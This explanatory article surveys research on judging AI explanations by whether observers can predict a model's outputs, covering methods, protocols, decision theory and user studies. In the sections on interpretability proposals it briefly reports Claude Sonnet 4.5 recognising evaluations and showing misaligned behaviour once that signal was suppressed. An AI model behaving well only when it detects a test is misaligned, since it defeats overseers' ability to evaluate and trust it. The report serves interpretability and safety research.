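# Judging explanations by whether they let an observer predict a model's decisions

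## What does it mean to test an explanation by prediction?

An AI model takes an input and returns an output. It might label a photograph, decide on a loan application or answer a question. Most current models are neural networks, which compute their outputs through too many numerical operations for a person to follow. Researchers have therefore built methods that explain a model's outputs in terms people can understand, and they have had to work out how to tell good explanations from bad ones. One way is to ask people whether an explanation makes sense to them. Another is to test whether it helps someone predict the model's outputs on other inputs.

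In a test of this second kind, the explanation is about a target model's decisions, and an observer tries to predict them. The observer may be a student, a paid online worker or, in much recent work, a language model (a system that reads and writes text).

Investigators test explanations by prediction because the true causes of a model's behaviour are usually unknown, as Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) point out in *Would this change your answer?*, so nobody can compare an explanation with them directly. But an explanation usually implies something about other inputs, which anyone can check. In one of their cases, Google's Gemma-3-27B had to explain a 50-line animation script. It stated that the function call randomNum(10, 2) returns values from 2 to 9, when it really returns 2 to 11. The proposed explanation was that the names of the function's parameters, max and min, had misled the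 model. If so, neutral names should remove the error. When the investigators renamed the parameters a and b, the mistake fell from 26 of 30 responses to 1 of 30. An observer given the explanation could have predicted this drop, while one who thought Gemma was simply bad at arithmetic would have predicted no change.

### The main kinds of explanation

A feature attribution scores each part of the input by how much it pushed the output, and in which direction. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, show one for a model that labels film reviews positive or negative. The model labelled the review "Pretty much sucks, but has a funny moment or two" as positive. LIME, a widely used attribution method, gave positive weight to "funny" and "moment" and a modest negative weight to "sucks".

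Concept explanations group features such as single words or pixels into broader ideas that a person might recognise, as Poché, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) describe in *ConSim*. For a model that sorts short biographies by profession, such an explanation might list the words that most strongly trigger the concept "hospital work" and rate that concept as highly important for the label "nurse".

Other tools turn activations, the numbers a neural network computes internally while processing an input, into descriptions in ordinary language. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduced one such tool, the natural language autoencoder. The user picks a position in the text and receives a free-form description of the activations there. At the word "max" in the animation script, the tool might return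 "upper limit of a range".

Language models can also explain their own outputs in words, which is called self-explanation. In *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) give the example of a model that answers yes to "Can eagles fly?" and adds that all birds can fly. Chain of thought is the reasoning a language model writes before its answer. Asked whether a monkey would outlive a human, a model might first write that monkeys live about 20 years and people about 80, then answer no. Chen and colleagues expected such reasoning to reveal more about the decision than an explanation written afterwards, but found no substantial advantage.

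### Plausible, faithful, simulatable

Plausibility is how convincing an explanation seems to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it describes what produced the model's decision. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) drew this distinction in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* because many authors had confused the two. Simulatability is how well an observer can predict the model's outputs, so it is a property of the model and the observer together. An explanation does well on this measure if it helps the observer predict those outputs better.

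An example shows how the three properties differ. Suppose a bank's model refuses nearly every applicant from a few postcodes and approves nearly everyone else. A refused applicant asks why.

The bank might falsely answer that her income was too low for the sum she wanted. Any loan officer would find that plausible, but an observer who relied on it would wrongly predict the bank's decisions on well-paid applicants inside those postcodes and badly paid ones outside them.

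The bank might instead hand over all the model's weights. Chen and colleagues note that raw weights are faithful by definition. But hardly anyone could use them to predict a decision, or find them convincing.

Or the bank might say that the model refuses people whose telephone numbers begin with certain digits. This rule is unfaithful because the model never sees telephone numbers, and most people would think it absurd. But if dialling codes follow the same districts as the postcodes, an observer who applies this rule will predict almost every decision correctly.

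The first of these failures occurs in real models. Chen and colleagues asked GPT-4 whether it is hard to get a BLT, a bacon sandwich, in Casablanca. GPT-4 answered yes, explaining that Morocco is a Muslim-majority country where people do not commonly eat pork. A reader would then expect it to answer yes to the same question about pork belly, but it answered no. Although the explanation was coherent and factually correct, it led the reader to a wrong prediction.

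Researchers disagree about how closely simulatability and faithfulness are related. Chen and colleagues treat simulatability as a special case of faithfulness in which a human makes the predictions. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) hold in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict the model's decisions on related inputs, and they measure faithfulness by how much it helps. The telephone rule is still a reason to distinguish the two terms.

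*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) defines a further property, utility, as whether an explanation helps users achieve their goals, such as deciding when to rely on the model. An explanation can also be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Its users would trust the better-looking highlights and make better decisions, although the highlights don't reflect how the model decides.

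### Forward and counterfactual simulation

In forward simulation the observer predicts the target model's output on a new input. Hase and Bansal ran the task with trained undergraduates in four steps:

1. The observer studies 16 inputs together with the model's outputs, without explanations.
2. The observer predicts the model's outputs on 16 or 32 new inputs, with the study examples out of sight.
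3. The observer goes back to the same 16 examples, which now come with explanations.
4. The observer predicts the same new inputs again, and the experimenters compare the two rounds.

Counterfactual simulation concerns an altered version of an input the observer has already seen. The observer receives the original input, the model's output on it and the altered input, and predicts the output on the altered one. In a second round the observer has all of this plus an explanation of the original decision. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) puts the design in symbols. With x for the original input, y for the model's output on it, x′ for the altered input and e for the explanation, the observer P makes two predictions:

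without the explanation: P(x, y, x′)

with the explanation: P(x, y, e, x′)

Only e differs between them. Hase and Bansal's altered version of the film review read "Mostly just bothers, but looks a funny moment or two". LIME's weights suggest that the label should stay positive, since "funny" and "moment" remain and "bothers" has much the same effect as "sucks". The model did label it positive. Among observers who had either LIME's explanation or one from a method based on similar past examples, correct predictions on this item rose from three of six to five of six.

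In both tasks, the observer predicts what the model will do, whether or not the model is right. People easily slip into giving the answer they believe, so *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) explicitly told participants to predict the "robot's" answer and set aside their own opinion. Hase and Bansal also guarded against this mistake by choosing inputs on which the model was wrong as often as it was right, so that an observer who always gave the true label would do no better than chance.

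### The usual protocol, with a worked example

Many studies divide the test into three phases, which Poché and colleagues call the initial, learning and evaluation phases. A study could, for example, use another loan model, this time one whose rule nobody has worked out.

In the initial phase, the observer learns that the model approves or refuses loans and is given each applicant's income, debts, employment history and address. The observer may also receive a general explanation of the model. In the learning phase, the observer studies a batch of past applications along with the model's decisions. Observers in one condition also get an explanation of each decision, while those in the comparison condition do not. In the evaluation phase, all observers see 100 new applications without decisions or explanations and write down what they predict the model will decide for each.

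Say the observer gets 70 of the 100 right without explanations and 82 right with them. Then

simulatability gain = accuracy with explanations − accuracy without = 82 − 70 = 12 percentage points.

The baseline score of 70 reflects what the observer could work out from common sense about lending and from the examples alone, so it should not be credited to the explanations. Some studies also rescale the gain to allow for how much room the baseline left for improvement. The gain of 12 is a net figure, so the explanations may have corrected 20 predictions and spoiled 8 others. If the two scores come from different people and each prediction counts as independent, the usual 95% margin on the gain is about 12 points either way, so a true gain close to zero is only just ruled out.

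Researchers can take the two scores from the same people or from different people. Hase and Bansal tested the same people twice. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, put different participants in each condition, because people who see the same material twice may improve from practice alone.

### Why the test inputs must be new

Explanations often contain the decision they explain. LIME's display includes the model's predicted output, and a letter that begins "We refused this loan because" states the decision in its first line. If observers had to predict that same decision, they could score perfectly by copying it, whether or not they understood the model. This problem is called label leakage, and it is why the three-phase protocol withholds explanations during evaluation. Counterfactual simulation shows observers the explanation, but the explanation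 concerns the original input, so they still have to infer the model's decision on the altered one.

Testing on new inputs also fits the reasons people want explanations. Colin and colleagues draw on the view in psychology that the purpose of explanation is to help people learn and generalise, so someone who has grasped a rule should be able to apply it to new cases. An explanation that held for only one loan application would do little to help a bank predict a model's decisions on the next thousand.

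But the new inputs can be too remote from the original. Mayne and colleagues discuss an example from Chen and colleagues in which a model answers that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea by comparing their weights, 2 grams against 1. The follow-up question is whether a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill. To predict the answer, an observer needs to know what weight the model would give for a dollar bill, which no explanation of the hummingbird answer would include. For their own tests, Mayne and colleagues used real records that differed from the original in at most two features, such as those of two heart patients who differed only in age.

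### Where the idea came from

The idea of testing explanations by prediction took its present shape in 2016 and 2017. In August 2016, the US defence research agency DARPA presented its explainable-AI programme to prospective bidders. The slides, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Gunning, 2016), include a framework for measuring explanations. It lists users' ratings of clarity and usefulness under "User Satisfaction", and measures of what users have understood under "Mental Model", including "'What will it do' prediction". The programme ran from 2017 to 2021, according to its toolkit site, XAITK.

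Later in 2016, *Examples are not enough, learn to criticize! Criticism for Interpretability* (Kim, Khanna and Koyejo, 2016) defined a method as interpretable if a user can "correctly and efficiently predict the method's results". In a small pilot based on this definition, participants saw examples from six groups of animal pictures and then assigned a new picture to one of the groups. Jitkrittum (2017) reports the results in journal-club slides with the same title as the paper. Accuracy was 87.5% when people saw both typical and untypical examples, 75% with typical examples only, and 56% with all the raw images. The definition matters more than these results, because the pilot had only four participants and they predicted how pictures were grouped, not the decisions of a trained model.

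Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, named the two simulation tasks, but their versions differed from the ones used now. In forward simulation, the observer saw an explanation of the same input whose output they had to predict, and in counterfactual simulation, people had to work out what to change in an input to get a desired output. Hase and Bansal replaced the second task with predicting outputs for inputs already edited, which is easier to run at scale than asking people to invent edits. Doshi-Velez and Kim also listed a simpler task, in which people choose which of two explanations they think is better, and did not rank the three.

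## Why prefer prediction to how convincing an explanation is?

Asking people which explanation they find better is quicker and cheaper than having them predict a model's outputs, and practitioners often rely on something similar. In *Position*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used explanation methods. Fifteen had compared explanations with expert knowledge, which tests whether an explanation looks right to someone who knows the subject. Only four had run user studies, and fifteen complained that they did not know how to check an explanation's quality.

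An explanation can be convincing without giving the model's real reason for a decision. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, imagine a model that reads the film review "Interesting movie about the history of Iran, only disappointed that it's so short". The model wrongly labels the review negative because it associates the word "Iran" with negative reviews. But its designers trained it to highlight the words that people would cite as reasons, so it highlights "disappointed". Readers would probably rate this explanation highly, but if they relied on it, they would expect the label to stay negative when "Hawaii" replaces "Iran", and the model would switch to positive.

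### The argument and its premises

The case for scoring explanations by prediction rests on four premises:

1. The true causes of a model's decision are usually unknown.
2. Anyone can check a prediction of the model's output.
3. Persuasiveness alone does not improve an observer's predictions.
4. Prediction puts very different kinds of explanation on one scale.

Researchers sometimes know the causes, or can test for them. They can alter a component inside a model and see whether the outputs change as the explanation implies. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a language model that sorts lists. If an explanation correctly identifies the component that compares items, intervening on that component should swap two chosen items and leave everything else unchanged. This works best for tasks as well defined as sorting. For most decisions,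 researchers fall back on indirect tests of faithfulness, and *Position* notes that a method may pass some of these tests and fail others.

Knowing what caused a decision does not guarantee a good explanation of it. In some text classifiers, a selector highlights words and a predictor decides from those words alone. The highlighted words are faithful by the usual definition, since the predictor saw nothing else. But when Jacovi and Goldberg trained another classifier on the positions of the highlights, without the words, it predicted the decision more often than chance. For one such model on film reviews, it reached 69% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. The selector may already have made the decision and passed it on through the pattern of highlights. If so, a reader who took the highlighted words as the reasons for the decision would misunderstand the model. The result does not prove,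 however, that the predictor used the pattern.

Predictions are easier to check. *The Standard Interpretable Model* (2026) counts "a human can predict this model on unseen inputs" among the claims that user studies can show to be false. How much such a check reveals depends on the inputs, however. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, discuss a model that translates English into Spanish and has to choose a gender for "the doctor". Suppose that in its training data every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor. A researcher finds a neuron that makes the model choose the masculine form. The neuron may respond to doctors, which would suggest bias, or to men, which would not. Both explanations predict the same translations for every sentence that resembles the training data. Only a sentence about, say, a female doctor or a male nurse can separate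 them. (Whether success on such sentences would also establish the mechanism is a further question.)

The premise about persuasion is the weakest of the four. A convincing but false explanation loses points when it misleads observers, as GPT-4's account of the BLT did, but an explanation with no content can sometimes gain points. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) reanalysed an experiment in which people judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive. Highlights from LIME raised their accuracy by 10 percentage points, and randomly highlighted words raised it by 7, with overlapping margins of error. These people were judging the reviews, not predicting the model's decisions, so the finding may not carry over. It is still a good reason to include a dummy explanation in any test.

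Guo and colleagues used a common scale to compare four kinds of explanation for a model that reads chest X-rays. Similar and contrasting past cases carried more information about whether the patient was ill than two feature-attribution methods did, which ratings of clarity could not have shown. But a score of this kind applies only to the task it was measured on. Explanations helped by 7 to 10 points in the hotel experiment, while in another experiment, on the sentiment of product reviews, four types of explanation changed accuracy by between −2 and +1 points. Moshkovitz and colleagues therefore ask evaluators to specify the task, the people involved and what counts as success, rather than use a universal benchmark.

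### Explanations as signals for a decision

Decision theory offers a precise way to do this. On the account that the computer scientist Jessica Hullman and her co-workers give, an explanation is a signal, and it is worth whatever improvement it brings to a stated decision. Hullman, in *Interpretability research already has a framework for actionability. It's called decision theory*, illustrates this with an auditor who has to work out whether a model's training data included toxic comments. The decision has five parts:

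- **State:** the training data included toxic comments (s = 1) or did not (s = 0).
- **Action:** the auditor flags the model (a = 1) or does not (a = 0).
- **Payoff:** u(a, s) = 1 if a = s, and 0 otherwise.
- **Signal:** the auditor sees a prompt, the model's continuation of it, and an explanation that lists the most important internal features with a description of each.
- **Prior:** the auditor knows how common toxic training is among the models under audit.

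The features come from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activations down into a large dictionary of features, only a few of which are active at a time.

The value of a signal v is the difference between the best expected payoff with it and the best expected payoff without it:

without the signal: R₀ = maxₐ E[u(a, s)]

with the signal: R = Eᵥ[ maxₐ E[u(a, s) | v] ]

value of information: Δ = R − R₀

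Suppose half of all the models had toxic training. An auditor who sees nothing can do no better than guess, so R₀ = 0.5. Suppose also that an ideal auditor, who knows exactly how often each signal accompanies each kind of training, would be right 80% of the time. Then Δ = 0.3, and no auditor with the same signal can do better than 0.8. If a real auditor scores 0.60 without the list of features and 0.66 with it, the explanation raised her score by 0.06, leaving it 0.14 below the ideal auditor's.

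The prediction test is a special case in which the state is the target model's output on a new input, the action is the observer's guess, and the payoff is 1 for a correct guess. The explanation's value to the observer is then the simulatability gain. But Guo and colleagues include prediction, along with people's own ratings of interpretability, among the measures that researchers use without tying them to a purpose. By their standard, predicting a model's outputs matters when someone's decision depends on them, as when a bank wants to know, before using a model, whom the model will refuse.

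Their most surprising result is that an explanation computed from the input and the model's output adds nothing for an ideal auditor who already has both, because that auditor could work out anything the explanation implies about the state. Such explanations can help real observers only because they don't use all the information they have. Hullman concludes that the ceiling depends on the task, not the explanation method, so researchers should calculate it before they recruit anyone. If R is barely above R₀, no explanation could have done well, and a poor result would not be evidence against the method.

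This conclusion depends on the explanation containing nothing beyond the input and output, and an audit can easily break that condition. Two models with different training may return the same continuation while their activations differ. Even an ideal auditor could then learn something new about the training from a description of those activations.

Guo and colleagues also ran a version of the audit. They trained two models, one with toxic comments in its data and one without, and used a language model, Qwen3-14B, as the auditor. Explanations listing one or two features did not improve its accuracy. Three features improved it by 2 percentage points, four features by 3 points, and five features by 4 points. An ideal auditor would have gotten nearly all the available information from three features. This calculation shows that the gains were small because the auditor left most of the information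 unused, not because the features were uninformative.

Hullman also warns that in user studies generally, researchers often give participants one scoring rule, or none, and then analyse the results with another. A participant who answers cautiously because she thinks errors are heavily penalised will look incompetent if the analysis counts only correct answers. Prediction tests can avoid this mismatch fairly easily, because the experimenters can tell observers that each correct prediction earns one point.

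### Calls to judge interpretability by use

In 2025 and 2026, several groups of researchers called on explainability researchers to show results outside their own field. One reason was that earlier results had been disappointing. Guo and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 370 studies of people making decisions with AI assistance, which found that explanations did not significantly improve the decisions. Another reason was that researchers rarely tested their methods with users. Moshkovitz and colleagues used a language model to classify 617 explainability papers from three leading machine-learning conferences. The model classified 56% as claiming to evaluate faithfulness, but only 11% as including a user study.

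The most prominent call came in December 2025, in Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. The company's mechanistic interpretability team had been trying to work out the computations inside neural networks. It now proposed to measure progress with "proxy tasks", objective tests that stand in for a larger goal such as detecting a deceptive model.

The team drew the lesson partly from its work on sparse autoencoders, which took up much of 2024. It had measured them by how closely they could reconstruct a model's activations using few features. The scores improved, but nobody could tell how a given error affected the autoencoders' usefulness. The team learned more by testing the prediction that, if the features were as meaningful as researchers hoped, classifiers built on a few of them would cope better with unfamiliar data. Mostly, they did not. The autoencoders proved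 better at finding things nobody had thought to look for.

In a second example, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had shown no misaligned behaviour on the company's existing tests, but it had become good at recognising tests. When researchers used a simple technique to subtract the internal signal associated with being tested, misaligned behaviour appeared in about 8% of cases. They did this with a very incomplete understanding of the model.

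*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* also warns that people who optimise for a proxy may improve only the proxy. For example, a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions, such as "I should lie now", could score perfectly on a benchmark and still miss real deception.

Orgad and colleagues want researchers to judge interpretability by what it enables people to do. They call work actionable if its findings guide decisions that people would not otherwise have made, in pursuit of goals outside interpretability. They grade such work on how precisely it specifies the action and how well it demonstrates the benefit. They also object to comparing interpretability methods only with each other. For example, if the aim is to make a model refuse dangerous requests, a method that manipulates the model's internals should have to outperform a well-written prompt.

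Lee and colleagues set three standards. A claim about a model should be falsifiable, meaning that some test could prove it wrong; reproducible across repeated runs and changes in the data; and predictive of failures that nobody has yet seen. Ayonrinde and Jaburi, in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, go further and make falsifiability part of the definition of the field. Lee and colleagues rated four families of methods, and none met all three standards:

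| Method | Falsifiable | Reproducible | Predictive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoders | maybe | no | maybe |
| Concept bottleneck models, which route decisions through concepts chosen by experts | yes | maybe | no |
| Attention weights, which show how much the model draws on each word | no | no | no |
| Probes, small classifiers that look for specific information in activations | maybe | yes | maybe |

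These ratings are judgements rather than measurements. The standard of predictiveness is also broader than the prediction test. The standard requires a hypothesis about what should happen under stated conditions, which might concern a neuron, a whole class of inputs or the effect of an intervention. An observer who guesses outputs correctly from long familiarity with a model would pass the prediction test without such a hypothesis.

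These proposals all reject persuasiveness as a measure of success, but they do not all replace it with prediction. Google DeepMind holds that a correct prediction derived from a hypothesis can be a proxy task in its own right. Orgad and colleagues would still want to know what someone did with the prediction.

### The case for human judgement

People want explanations for many purposes besides prediction. Jacovi and Goldberg, drawing on Tim Miller's survey of the social sciences, mention learning, checking someone else's understanding, teaching, assigning blame, and justifying or persuading. An explanation that serves one of these purposes may do little for prediction, and vice versa.

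The applicant whom a bank refuses because of her postcode wants to contest only that decision. The rule about telephone numbers would not help her appeal, however well it predicts the bank's decisions. She needs to know the actual reason for the refusal, in terms that she and an official can discuss. Somebody must then decide whether a postcode is a fair reason, which no accuracy score can settle. European data-protection law already reflects the need for such a discussion. Orgad and colleagues note that it restricts automated decisions with significant effects and requires safeguards that include human intervention.

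People also read explanations as reasons, whether or not a model has any. Jacovi and Goldberg call this social attribution. We attribute beliefs and aims to a machine just as we say that someone drank water because she was thirsty. If a translation system always makes doctors male, a user may conclude that it "believes" all doctors are men. Highlighted words invite similar interpretations. One reader may think the model first summarised the text and then decided from the summary, so the other words played no part. Another may think it decided first and then picked out supporting evidence, so the other words might have mattered a great deal. Examining the model cannot show which interpretation people adopt, so researchers have to study the people.

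An explanation used for teaching must also be understandable. Orgad and colleagues describe research that extracted new chess concepts from AlphaZero, a program far stronger than any person, and taught them to grandmasters. A list of AlphaZero's likely moves would have been of little use to grandmasters who could not understand the ideas behind them. Doctors are likewise unlikely to act on an explanation they cannot follow, however accurate it is.

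These are good reasons to involve people and to care whether they understand, but weaker reasons to reward explanations for being convincing. An applicant who believes the bank's false answer about her income will waste her appeal on the wrong point. The test of a chess lesson is whether the grandmaster plays better afterwards. *A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine* (2022) calls social attribution a double-edged sword because it can make an explanation more plausible without making it more faithful.

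Jacovi and Goldberg reject plausibility as a goal. They argue that persuasion may suit whoever provides the explanation, but the person receiving it wants to understand the decision. They regard the pursuit of plausibility as an ethical issue, especially when the model is wrong, because a convincing explanation can then turn an innocent mistake into something like a lie. In their view, people should first understand how the model reached its decision and then judge for themselves whether the steps were sensible. Human judgement remains essential, but it is applied to the decision rather than to how convincing the explanation is. A prediction test with human observers can support this judgement by showing whether they have understood the model correctly.

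### Does chasing a score give up understanding?

Other critics agree that persuasiveness is a poor guide but distrust the scores that would replace it. In *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, Yogesh distinguishes two scoreboards, one for understanding a model and one for improving a chosen result. He fears that the second will displace the first. Studying a model's internals takes a lot of resources, and if researchers must also beat less demanding methods that ignore the internals, the projects that survive will be those that improved the chosen result, whether or not they helped anyone understand the model.

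Bau (2025), in *In Defense of Curiosity*, answered the DeepMind proposal with the story of Venetian glassmaking. Orgad and colleagues summarise his argument as saying that nobody yet knows which techniques will lead to useful insights, so researchers should be free to follow their curiosity. A reader of the DeepMind post made the similar point that Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how their theories would change the world.

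Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, makes the most developed case for full understanding in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. He compares behavioural experiments to debugging a program by printing out a few values at a time, which gives a partial and sometimes misleading picture, whereas a proper debugger exposes many false assumptions at once. He also expects future AI systems to differ greatly from current ones, so a fix that works for unknown reasons may fail on them without warning. Someone who knows why the fix works is more likely to foresee the failure. One objection, made in a reply to Gao, is that full understanding may be unattainable, because a large model contains far more detail than a person can hold in mind, and any part left unexamined might overturn the explanation.

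The two camps' positions are closer than their slogans. The DeepMind team wants some researchers to keep doing curiosity-driven science, though it thinks too many already do. Moshkovitz and colleagues exempt work aimed at scientific understanding from their criticism. Gao, too, wants measurement. One of his preferred tests replaces a model's activations with values simulated from an explanation and checks whether the model still performs as well. This also tests prediction, but of the model's internals instead of its outputs. He reports that every existing technique scores zero on the strictest tests researchers have devised. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* (2025) proposes a compromise in which researchers train an AI assistant to predict a model's behaviour from its activations, but make it use a short list of concepts that people can inspect.

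They disagree about how far success on today's tests can be trusted to carry over to situations nobody can test yet. The DeepMind team expects the first dangerous systems to resemble current language models if they arrive soon, so methods that work now should remain useful. Gao expects a larger difference, and he thinks behaviour may fail to distinguish the hypotheses that matter most, such as whether a model is secretly working against its developers. The case of Claude Sonnet 4.5 gives some support to both sides. An observer who predicted that it would behave well on Anthropic's original tests would have been right every time, and only an intervention on its internals revealed the problem. But that intervention was simple, and it worked long before anyone fully understood the model.

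## Do convincing explanations help people predict a model?

If people could tell which explanations help them, researchers could ask for ratings instead of running slower prediction tests. Hase and Bansal checked this in 2020 by collecting ratings and predictions from the same students.

### Ratings and gains compared

The 32 students made 2,166 predictions about small neural networks. Some networks labelled film reviews as positive or negative, and others used personal records to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. The experiment was the first to combine four controls: test inputs separate from the explained ones, a baseline round without explanations, an even split of right and wrong model outputs, and a required prediction for every item. If students could skip items, an explanation method that covers only a few easy inputs could look better than it is.

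Besides LIME, Hase and Bansal tested four methods. Anchor looks for a short rule, such as the presence of one word, that almost guarantees the model's output. The prototype method shows the stored example most similar to the input, as measured by the model. The decision-boundary method edits the input step by step until the output flips. The composite method combines LIME with these three.

Students rated the explanations from 1 to 7 on the question "Does this explanation show me why the system thought what it did?" The table shows the average ratings alongside the simulatability gains, which are in percentage points and combine forward and counterfactual simulation.

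| Method | Rating, film reviews | Gain, film reviews | Rating, income | Gain, income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 4.78 | +0.99 | 5.36 | +11.25 |
| Anchor | 3.86 | +1.71 | 4.99 | +5.01 |
| Prototype | 4.45 | +3.68 | 4.20 | +1.68 |
| Decision boundary | 3.85 | −1.93 | 4.61 | +5.27 |
| Composite | 4.47 | +3.80 | 5.10 | +0.33 |

Each gain has a 95% margin of error of roughly 9 to 13 points. Only LIME's gain on the income task exceeds its margin, and the true gain could be anywhere from about 2 to 20 points. When Hase and Bansal instead divided the responses by type of simulation, the prototype method raised accuracy in counterfactual simulation by 9.5 points, barely more than its margin. There are 20 comparisons in all, and about one in 20 would pass the usual threshold by chance, so even these two gains need to be replicated.

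Students rated LIME highest on both tasks, but it clearly helped them predict the model only on the income task. They rated the composite explanations almost as highly, though these helped very little on the income task. However, LIME was also the most helpful method on that task, and five averages are too few to show whether higher-rated explanations help more.

Hase and Bansal also analyzed individual answers in counterfactual simulation to see whether students predicted better from explanations they had rated highly. A rating of 5 rather than 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 points on film reviews, and between −2.6 and +5.3 points on the income task. Both ranges include zero, but they also include gains large enough to be useful. The experiment found no evidence that ratings predict usefulness, but it did not rule this out.

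One of the failures suggests why a sensible-looking explanation may not help. The model had labelled this review positive: "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events". Anchor gave the word "bittersweet" as the only condition for that label. Students then had to predict the label of an altered version, "A teary film, simple in form but vibrant with devoid events". This version doesn't contain "bittersweet", so Anchor's rule didn't help them predict its label. LIME didn't help either, because it had assigned tiny weights to the words that changed. The model labelled the altered version negative, and only 7 of 13 predictions across all the methods were right.

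### From small classifiers to language models

These numbers, including the 11-point gain with LIME, are a poor guide to how well explanations would help people predict a language model, which can read long documents and write anything in reply. The income network had just two hidden layers of 50 units each, and every network chose between two labels.

Language models also explain themselves in fluent prose rather than lists of word weights, and developers train them partly on what people approve of. The gap between how convincing and how helpful explanations are could therefore be wider for them. People would probably have the same difficulties with language models, though. For example, some of the students reported that by the time they had to predict, they had trouble remembering what they had learned from the examples.

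Chen and colleagues took the question to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023, using two measures. From the explanation that eagles can fly because all birds can, a reader would infer that the model will also answer yes to "Can penguins fly?" If it answers no, the explanation has misled the reader. Precision measures how often such inferences are right:

precision = follow-up questions where the inferred answer matches the model's ÷ follow-up questions for which the explanation implies an answer

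Say the explanation implies answers about penguins, sparrows, owls and ducks, and the model says no only to penguins. Precision is then 3 out of 4, or 75%. Generality measures how varied those questions are:

generality = 1 − average similarity between pairs of those questions

"Humans do not consume meat" is more general than "Muslims do not consume pork" because it implies answers to a wider range of questions. An explanation can be general but imprecise, like the one about birds, or precise but so narrow that it hardly helps with new questions. Chen and colleagues found almost no correlation between generality and precision.

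Language models wrote the follow-up questions, ten for each explanation on a set of yes/no questions that take several steps of reasoning. Paid workers who had passed a qualifying exam then inferred the model's answers. People can disagree about what an explanation implies. For example, if a model compares the lifespans of monkeys and people, some readers think this implies how it would answer "Can turtles outlive sharks?" and others don't. Chen and colleagues therefore told the workers to infer an answer only if the explanation logically implied one, using common knowledge to fill any gaps. Even so, the workers agreed with each other only moderately. GPT-4 replaced the workers as observer on a second task, in which the model picks the reply that people would prefer.

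| Precision (%) | GPT-3.5, chain of thought | GPT-3.5, explained afterwards | GPT-4, chain of thought | GPT-4, explained afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no questions | 77.3 | 76.8 | 81.1 | 83.9 |
| Choosing the preferred reply | 86.3 | 85.2 | 93.0 | 91.5 |

About one inference in five was wrong on the yes/no questions. Guessing would get half of them right, but these scores are not simulatability gains, because nobody predicted the answers without an explanation. A reader who expected GPT-4 to get easy questions right might also have scored well. The measure can at least detect bad explanations, since precision fell from 83.4% to 38.2% when the experimenters made the models justify the answer they had not chosen.

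Chen and colleagues also had people score each explanation's plausibility, meaning its factual correctness and logical coherence. They calculated the correlation between plausibility and precision across the four explanations of each question, two from each model, and averaged it over all questions. The average was +0.012, or +0.021 when calculated from ranks. Different raters' plausibility scores correlated at about 0.38, so disagreement among raters cannot by itself explain a result so close to zero.

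The figure may also be low because four explanations of the same question by two related models differ little in precision, and small differences are hard to detect from a handful of follow-up questions. The result therefore applies to choosing among reasonably good explanations, and does not mean that an incoherent explanation would serve an observer just as well. But people make this kind of choice when they train a model by picking the better of two responses, and Chen and colleagues concluded that such training may not make explanations more precise.

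### More confident, hardly more accurate

In a January 2026 experiment, *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, 28 student volunteers predicted GPT-4's answers to yes/no questions, first without its explanations and then with them. The experiment used 50 questions, each with seven follow-ups. After each scenario relevant to the prediction, the volunteers rated from 1 to 5 how confident they were that they could work out the model's answer.

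Average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38, while accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%. With 700 predictions in each round, that is about 14 more correct answers. If the predictions are independent, the 95% margin on that gain is about 5 points either way, so the true gain could be zero. Confidence may also have risen partly because people were considering the same material a second time. Confidence in one's own prediction is not quite a rating of the explanation, but it matters in practice because someone who feels surer without being more accurate sees less reason to check.

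The type of follow-up question affected volunteers' accuracy much more than the explanations did. Some follow-ups overturned an assumption in the original question, for example by supposing that France had a president instead of a king. Volunteers predicted only 36% of these answers correctly without explanations and 40% with them, both worse than guessing. When the follow-up added background facts, their accuracy rose from 76% without explanations to 82% with them. Each type had only 100 predictions per round, so neither increase is strong evidence by itself.

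The volunteers' written reasons show that explanations helped when they stated a criterion that the model also applied to the follow-up question. For example, one volunteer read that American schools offer free or cheaper lunches to eligible pupils, and reasoned that few pupils are guaranteed a lunch. In other cases, a persuasive detail misled people, and some changed a correct prediction to a wrong one. GPT-4 had compared mail carriers with workers in more dangerous jobs, and one volunteer took this to mean that it would judge police officers to be in danger.

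Language models acting as observers in the same study gained far more than the people did. More fluent explanations do not necessarily help them either. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, a language-model observer gained 10 to 17 points from a plain template that quoted the most important sentence, but only about 2 points when another model rewrote the evidence in smoother prose.

### Do automatic faithfulness scores work better?

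Researchers who distrust ratings often use scores that a computer can calculate without human judgments. A common one for image classifiers is Deletion, which removes the pixels that an explanation marks as most important, a few at a time, and records how fast the model's confidence falls. A steep fall suggests that the explanation was right about which pixels mattered.

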